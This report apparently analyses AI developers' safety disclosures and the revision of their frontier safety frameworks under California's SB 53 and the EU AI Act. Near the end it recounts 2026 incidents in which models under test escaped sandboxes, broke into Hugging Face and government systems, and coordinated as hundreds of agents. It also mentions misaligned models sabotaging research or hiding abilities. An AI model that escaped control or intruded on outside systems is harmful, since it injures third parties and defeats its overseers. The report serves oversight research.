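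This ranking differs sharply from the Transparency Index. IBM scored 95 on the Index and 53 percent on the White House list, while OpenAI scored 35 on the Index and 83 percent on the list. The White House list covers mostly safety and security, which frontier developers discuss more than they discuss training data, and was written with those developers in mind. Wang and colleagues note that some commitments, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

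Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent. Companies averaged 34.4 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

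The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies earned those points automatically because they make no models of that kind. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent.

The study cannot show that the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The researchers' automated search also covered actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so some of the evidence may predate the promises.

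### Twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a research organisation, looked only at safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider".

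The scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A more useful benchmark is a framework that copied the best answer any AI company has given on each criterion, which would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Nearly all the frameworks share several gaps. No company scores above 10 percent for committing to look for kinds of risk it has not already listed, and none reaches 25 percent for defining how much risk it will accept. Most companies describe research into keeping control of advanced models instead of safeguards they will use. Seven of the twelve score zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk is also zero.

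A single round of scores can't show whether SB 53's penalties have encouraged vague wording, since many of these frameworks were vague before any law applied to them. Testing for this effect requires comparing successive versions of the same document.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24 percent, ahead of much larger developers such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A framework written with help from the people who later grade it could score well for that reason alone.

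### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent of these assessments, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it openly intends the grades to put reputational pressure on companies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June.

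Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that had also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), seven scored lower than they had the previous December, and only Meta improved. Some grade changes mean very little. For example, OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

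The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than disclosure, including how models perform on safety benchmarks and which AI bills each company has supported or opposed. The "information sharing" part is the closest to disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect between the two editions.

On average, grades for information sharing barely changed for the five American companies, which California's law probably covers. Google DeepMind's and Meta's grades rose, while Anthropic's, OpenAI's and xAI's fell. Grades fell for all three Chinese companies, by about two-thirds of a grade on average. This could mean that the law kept American companies from becoming more secretive. But eight companies is a very small sample, the graders may have become stricter about some subjects, and the Chinese companies differ from the American ones in many other ways.

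The Future of Life Institute notes that Mistral, the leading European developer, came last despite the EU's strict law. This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because Mistral's American and Chinese rivals fall under the same law if they offer models in the EU, and the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine any of these companies.

### What scores leave out

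A company can earn as many points for a false statement as for a true one. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that scores well for defining a danger threshold, even though the threshold is too high to identify a dangerous model in time. A low score can be just as misleading. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what developers disclose about models after release, warns that missing information is not evidence of misconduct. Public scores also exclude anything a company tells a regulator in confidence.

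Scores depend on how thoroughly the scorers search. *ES-Trace* (2026) first scored code-writing models using only their model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with each model. Adding technical papers and other linked documents raised the average score from 1.77 to 2.82, although the companies had published nothing new. In the Transparency Index, an AI agent found information that human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information that the humans had found on eight.

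Companies can also tailor their disclosures to the scorecard. In 2025 the Transparency Index team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied the samples' format in almost every answer. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its score with "relatively modest effort". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers could treat its proposed standard as a maximum instead of a minimum.

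A company that writes its disclosures to score well may still have to publish something useful if the scorecard's questions are useful. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect model weights. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections, partly because the researchers had asked. The two studies covered different sets of companies, but some of the information was new to the public.

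The same difficulty affects scorecards based on law. *MÖVE* (2026) scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria from the EU AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, and the highest, 38, went to Apertus, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act. Apertus's score shows that developers can plan their documentation around a law, but it is weak evidence about commercial companies that would prefer to keep the same facts secret.

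The biggest weakness of these studies is that they have no unregulated comparison group. Nearly every company in them offers its models in the EU and therefore falls under the AI Act. The companies also face pressure from journalists, competitors and business customers, which changed over the same years. A rise in scores after a new law could have come from the law or any of these other pressures.

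### A study that could isolate the effect of law

A better study would compare topics as well as companies. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not how much energy their training uses or what they pay the people who label data. If the law increases disclosure, these developers' disclosure about catastrophic risk should increase more than their disclosure about the other topics. Companies the law doesn't cover should show a smaller difference or none.

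The numbers in this example are invented. They show the change in average score, in points out of 100, from before the law became likely to after it took effect.

| | Subjects in the law | Other subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the law | +20 | +8 | 12 |
| Companies outside it | +9 | +7 | 2 |

The estimated effect of the law is 12 − 2, or 10 points. Comparing subjects within a company removes the effect of anything that makes the company more open in general, such as a new group of business customers. Subtracting the result for companies outside the law removes the effect of a rise in public interest in catastrophic risk that affects all companies. The method still fails if journalists or customers begin asking only the largest companies about these risks. To account for this, researchers would need to measure press coverage and each company's share of business customers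 separately.

They would also have to fix the questions in advance, search the same kinds of document every year, and hide the company's name and the date from the scorers. The starting date should come well before the law passes, which for SB 53 means before September 2025.

The best test would compare similar companies on either side of a threshold, such as frontier developers with annual revenue just above and just below $500 million. New York's law allows another comparison, because an amendment excluded some start-ups that the first version would have covered. If those start-ups began to publish more when they expected to be covered and stopped doing so when the amendment passed, pressure from customers or the press would be an unlikely explanation.

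Both comparisons are limited because there are very few such companies. A study could look at hundreds of documents and still have only a dozen or so developers to compare, so a single unusual company like IBM could change the result.

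## How safety frameworks changed when the law began to apply to them

Comparing successive versions of one company's safety framework avoids some of the problems with scorecards, because the company stays the same and its earlier promises are on record. California's SB 53 gave these documents legal force on 1 January 2026, and several developers rewrote theirs in the months around that date. The law probably changed which risks the documents cover and how often developers review them. It is much less clear that the law made developers weaken their commitments, because they began doing so before it passed.

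### Tracing a commitment from one version to the next

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public framework from the 12 developers that have published one. The collection holds 43 framework files and nine related documents. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu traced 12 of their revisions in detail. Eight came with an explanation from the developer, and the other four, all by xAI, did not.

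The study compares commitments, meaning any statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the new one to see whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu also searched each new version for commitments that were not in the old one. In total, the study covers 710 commitments.

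A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. If a developer strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu counted the change as a weakening.

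Zhu then checked whether a reader of the developer's own changelog or announcement would have learned of each change. A change counts as announced if the reader would know that it happened and in which direction, partly announced if the developer named the subject but not the direction or substance, and silent if the developer did not mention the subject. One partly announced change came from Google DeepMind, which dropped the figure "2x" from its definition of dangerously fast AI research and reported only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

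These categories give two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is a convenient example. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and left 10 unmentioned:

strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

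One of the announced changes lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. One of the changes missing from its 12-item changelog replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

### What developers left out of their explanations

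In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, developers failed to fully announce 252 of 392 material changes (a strict rate of 64 percent). They did not mention 118 of those changes at all (a lenient rate of 30 percent). For the other 134, about a third of all changes, they named a broad subject but did not say what had changed.

Both rates depend on how finely the text is divided. If a company rewrites a section with six commitments and mentions only the section's main change, the other five count as unannounced. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

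Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of these were counted as strengthening the frameworks, the share would fall to just under half. These counts cannot show whether the new commitments made up for the losses.

Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, they failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. They announced weakenings less often in seven of the eight revisions, but the comparison often rests on very few cases. For example, Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened only four existing commitments. Zhu's significance test also probably overstates how certain the result is, because it treats every change as independent even though the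 same people wrote all the changes in a document.

The gap almost disappears under the lenient measure, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Developers mentioned the subjects of both kinds of change about equally often but were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker. If a company announces that it has improved its security rules, readers learn that some rules became stricter but are misled about any in that section that became looser. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide a change, since the staff who write a changelog may care most about what is new.

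Long explanations did not announce changes much more fully than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left 67 percent of material changes without a full announcement. Google DeepMind's account of its April 2026 revision was 358 words long and left 48 percent without one. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to measure this relationship well.

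Redlines, which are marked-up copies that show every edit, worked best for showing what had changed. Anthropic has published them for five revisions. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic did not fully announce two of them in its written summaries. In an earlier case, Obsolete clarified after publishing its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight a changed commitment on future safeguards, although a redline linked from the page did.

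### Before and after 1 January 2026

Zhu divided the eight explained revisions by whether the new version appeared before or after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate rose from 60 percent before (92 of 153 changes) to 67 percent after (160 of 239), and the lenient rate rose from 23 to 35 percent.

| Revision | New version published | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
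| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, first to second version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
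| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Comparing three revisions with five is not enough to show that the law made developers less open, and Zhu does not claim that it is. OpenAI appears only before the law, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after it, so the higher rate could reflect the habits of those three companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose by 11 points, while Google DeepMind's fell by 27.

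The earlier group also faced some legal pressure. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and one week before California's governor signed SB 53. The comparison also leaves out revisions with redlines. Anthropic published four of its five redlines after the law took effect, so its recent record is better than it looks in the table.

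The strict rate did not fall in this small sample, as it should have if SB 53's duty to justify revisions had made developers much more thorough. The share of changes that weakened existing commitments was slightly lower after the law (72 percent) than before it (78 percent), which doesn't suggest that the law caused a sharp increase in weakening.

Developers also added more commitments in the six revisions after the law took effect (121) than in the six before it (52, including xAI's). Meta added 57 of the 121, so this increase too could reflect one company's choices.

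### How far to trust the coding

No human coded the documents independently of Zhu. Zhu used a model from Anthropic's Claude family to help classify all 710 commitments, then reviewed 244 individually. When three fresh runs of the model produced some different results, Zhu re-examined 249 commitments and had new copies of the model classify them again without access to the earlier answers.

The re-examination lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent, but cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. Most of the reclassified changes went from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague changelog.

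Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the final results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact rates at which developers left changes unannounced.

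Agreement between Claude models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people with different training, because the models may misclassify a passage in the same way. The models come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu wrote the coding rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disputes. But Zhu has published the passages and classifications, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

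The study has no comparison outside AI. Nobody has measured how fully banks or airlines explain changes to their safety policies, so it is unclear whether the strict rate of 64 percent is unusually high.

### Duties to explain a revision

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and justify a new version of its framework when it makes a "material modification," but the law does not define that term. According to Zhu, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and to send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

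| Duty | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Explanation of a change | Justification for a material modification | Changelog that explains how and why |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days |
| Who receives the new version | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| List of every changed commitment | Not required | Not required |

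A developer can meet these duties without telling readers which promises became weaker. In March 2026 Anthropic revised the framework it had written for SB 53. In a changelog entry that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic explained that it had changed the risk levels in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", but it did not say whether the new levels are stricter. Readers can't check, because Anthropic no longer offers the earlier versions on the site that hosts the document.

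Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline would meet most of this requirement with little effort, but it marks a spelling correction and a dropped safeguard the same way, so readers would still need help to find the important edits. The AI Office already receives every signatory's updates and could compare them with the changelogs without any new law.

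Before SB 53, a developer could replace a framework without telling anyone. Zhu found nine files that companies had changed without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words so that its whole framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Today, a large frontier developer would probably have to publish a justification for such a change.

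### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two safety frameworks, a voluntary policy and a document for regulators. Anthropic first published its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It added the Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the older policy would describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

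OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and a few months after a dispute over one sentence in its Preparedness Framework. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It offers regulators a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". This document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code.

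The division between the compliance document and the voluntary policy matters because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework the law requires. If only the compliance document counts as that framework, a developer can revise its voluntary policy without justifying the change to the state, and a breach of the voluntary policy is harder to punish. The separation is incomplete, though, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them. OpenAI's legal document also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases, which might let a court treat those details as part of the legal framework.

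Gallagher, of the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this arrangement makes the vague promises enforceable but not the detailed ones. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. A comparison of matching passages supports part of this criticism.

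| Subject | Voluntary policy | Document for the law | Which is firmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: checks on security | Version 2.2 (2025): plan audits, which it expects to include independent review of threat models, sample tests of controls and attacks by expert testers | Version 2 (July 2026): controls undergo regular testing and independent review | The voluntary policy is more specific, but the legal document hedges less |
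| Anthropic: explaining revisions | Version 3.0 (2026): publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences | Version 2 (July 2026): publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update | The voluntary policy on speed, the legal document on reasons |
| OpenAI: outside testing | First version (2023): continue to enable outside research and government access | May seek advice from outside experts | The voluntary policy, until OpenAI made outside evaluation discretionary in 2025 |
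| OpenAI: releasing a risky model | Version 2 (2025): may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones | Will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it enough | The legal document |

The last row is the clearest exception to Gallagher's account. OpenAI's legal document contains no allowance for what competitors do. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and whether a model has reached one of its capability thresholds is partly a "holistic judgment", so a regulator would struggle to prove that OpenAI had released a model above the limit. OpenAI dropped its promise on outside testing before the legal document existed, so SB 53 can't have led it to write the separate document in order to drop that promise.

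The legal documents also cover some risks that the voluntary policies leave out. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so the law is probably one reason Anthropic still publicly describes how it manages them.

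EU law seems to have influenced the structure of OpenAI's document. Its main sections cover identifying risks, analyzing them, and deciding which to accept. The section headings closely match a template that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU Code. OpenAI also added a category for harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in elections. It describes its work on this risk as exploratory and sets no levels for it, though it defines three for cyberattacks.

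Anthropic's voluntary policy still shapes its legal framework. According to the changelog in Zhu's study, Anthropic revised its legal threshold for automated research on 24 July 2026 to match a change made to the voluntary policy 16 days earlier. A company that weakens a voluntary threshold can therefore make the same change to its legal framework if it publishes a justification.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

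Anthropic made the best-known of these revisions on 24 February 2026. Until then, its policy had tied required safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place.

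Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states, for example, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model for safety reasons only if the model could dramatically speed up AI research and either Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

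The new version also requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has removed important information from the public copy.

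Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. They first reacted negatively but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

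Zvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company releases one first.

Zhu counted 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or moved elsewhere when it wrote version 3.0, four that it strengthened, and 26 that it added. Anthropic openly explained why it ended its promise to pause. It did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now appeared only in the compliance framework.

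When it introduced the compliance framework, Anthropic had said SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That protection covers the compliance framework but did not cover the promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document.

Later revisions were smaller. According to Anthropic's page of updates (2026), version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

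### Publication dates and deadlines

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published their first frameworks between 3 and 11 February, and Nvidia followed on 17 February.

| Developer | First framework | Later versions |
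|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | None in Zhu's collection |
| xAI | 10 February 2025, as a draft | 20 August and 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 |

This is good evidence that a public deadline can lead companies to publish even when no law requires it, but weaker evidence about the quality of what they publish. Gallagher notes that xAI's draft was mostly placeholders, and that the fuller version of August 2025 came six months late.

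Not all developers revised their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. xAI published a new version two days before, and changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to one that begins "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", which is close to the statute's term. Microsoft revised its framework about a month after the law took effect, and Meta about three months after. Both companies may have thought that their existing documents already met the law's requirements. Amazon has published only one version, but this doesn't show that it broke any rule, since a yearly review need not lead to a change.

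xAI's December revision also doesn't fit a simple story in which legal duties lead to weaker promises. It strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. Six months later, shortly before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, xAI published a version that weakened 24 and strengthened 10.

### Liability, competition and experience

If developers fear liability for precise promises, later versions of their frameworks should contain fewer numbers, and xAI's revision of June 2026 fits that prediction. The earlier version allowed xAI to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new one requires only that each risk be "acceptable", with a margin of safety, in language that resembles the EU Code. But xAI also had a reason for the change that was unrelated to the law. Gallagher reports that the company had already released a coding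 model that failed the test, and had argued that the limit did not apply.

Microsoft's framework shows the clearest link between a law and a weaker commitment. In the first version, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, and it explains in the changelog that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the Code require a yearly review, so Microsoft seems to have treated the legal minimum as sufficient. Convenience explains the change at least as well as fear of a penalty, because Microsoft could easily have kept promising a review every six months.

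The timing suggests that liability was not the main cause. In October 2024, before any of these laws applied, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" while it prepared the required safeguards. OpenAI loosened its commitments the following April. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, had been pushing for the change since February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic then weakened its voluntary policy two months after it had a separate compliance framework, when it had less legal reason to do so.

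Developers are unlikely to say they made a promise vaguer to avoid being sued, so the fact that they don't list liability among their reasons proves little. Anthropic's legal exposure from the old policy may also have seemed uncertain even after the separation. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of pausing a frontier model.

The documents give stronger support to competition as an explanation for the changes. OpenAI's 2025 version lets it adjust safeguards in response to a rival's release. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when it decides whether to deploy. Anthropic's version 3.0 makes its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. These three close competitors added or expanded such provisions within a year, two of them before SB 53 became law.

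Anthropic says that competition influenced its decision. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This reasoning could be sincere, but it also allows a company to keep selling its models.

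Anthropic (2026) gives two further reasons. The first is that governments did not take action that might have bound its rivals too, which it blames on a political climate hostile to regulation. The second is that, over two and a half years, its capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were still unfinished when more powerful models became available.

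Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to stop work on a model if it found that the model had crossed a high threshold. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise to stop work could lead a company to assess risks less honestly. Removing the promise eases that pressure but also removes the main consequence of finding a danger.

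Experience explains changes in procedure most convincingly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some later changes made its policy more precise. In version 3.1, for example, Anthropic explained what it meant by doubling the pace of AI progress. Experience is a less convincing explanation when a developer deletes a number without a measurable replacement, as Google DeepMind did with its "2x" threshold. A company that had learned the number was wrong could have published a better one, or at least explained why it no longer had one.

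## Cases in which outsiders could check what a developer had published

Successive versions of a safety framework show what a developer promised, but not whether it kept its promises or told the truth about its models. Outsiders got at least some evidence about those questions in four disputes in 2026, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence came from sources such as a victim's report or an evaluator with access to internal data.

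### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove the main obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule this out and chose to be cautious.

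The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High for cybersecurity, and said OpenAI had apparently released this one without them. A misaligned model works against its own developer, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

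OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests and that internal experts agreed.

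Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that, under the framework, High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. A careful outsider had therefore already reached The Midas Project's reading, though without certainty. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, both found the text unambiguous.

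Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admits in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes through a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on TerminalBench, up from 64 percent for the previous version, according to Mowshowitz. The card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking exercises and reports that CAISI saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, a security company.

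Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated hacking and autonomy inconsistently. OpenAI could not rule out either ability, and it assumed for that reason that the model was highly capable at hacking, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy. This objection is more damaging than the one about wording because it applies on either reading of the framework.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, the office had announced no action over the release, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack. The lack of announced action doesn't clear OpenAI, because the state could have investigated without saying so, or decided that a case about disputed wording was too hard to win.

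The Midas Project relied on what OpenAI had published, including the High rating and the admission about autonomy tests, so the case helps show whether two of OpenAI's documents agree but is little help in judging whether either is true. Mowshowitz points out that SB 53 may therefore punish a company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. On this view, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before it released the model. OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in later versions of the framework, but it had not updated the document by September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control.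 The group also notes that the separate framework OpenAI wrote for regulators in May largely covers models released outside the company. A similar dispute over internal use might therefore never arise under that document.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems.

The public first heard about the OpenAI case from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July after stopping it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate case, in which an unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 July it announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according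 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of the statement includes no names or dates, so it doesn't show whether the European Commission heard before the public did. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed incident reports with the Commission at some point.

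More details emerged over the next four months. In August, OpenAI employees told a security conference that the models had worked together, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. In late September, the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A complaint that four nonprofits brought against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX adds an Australian government health database to the list (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

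The table compares KQED's July report with these later accounts, including details from Not For Private Gain and the California Department of Justice.

| Subject | July 2026 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the Hugging Face attack | A matter of hours | About two and a half days |
| Scale | Several models; three, according to Bloomberg | About 700 agents in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 in contact with each other |
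| First warning | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion | OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June |
| Other outside systems OpenAI's agents reached | GitHub | Also an Australian health database and websites of two US agencies |
| OpenAI's known losses of control during testing | Two | More than 80 |

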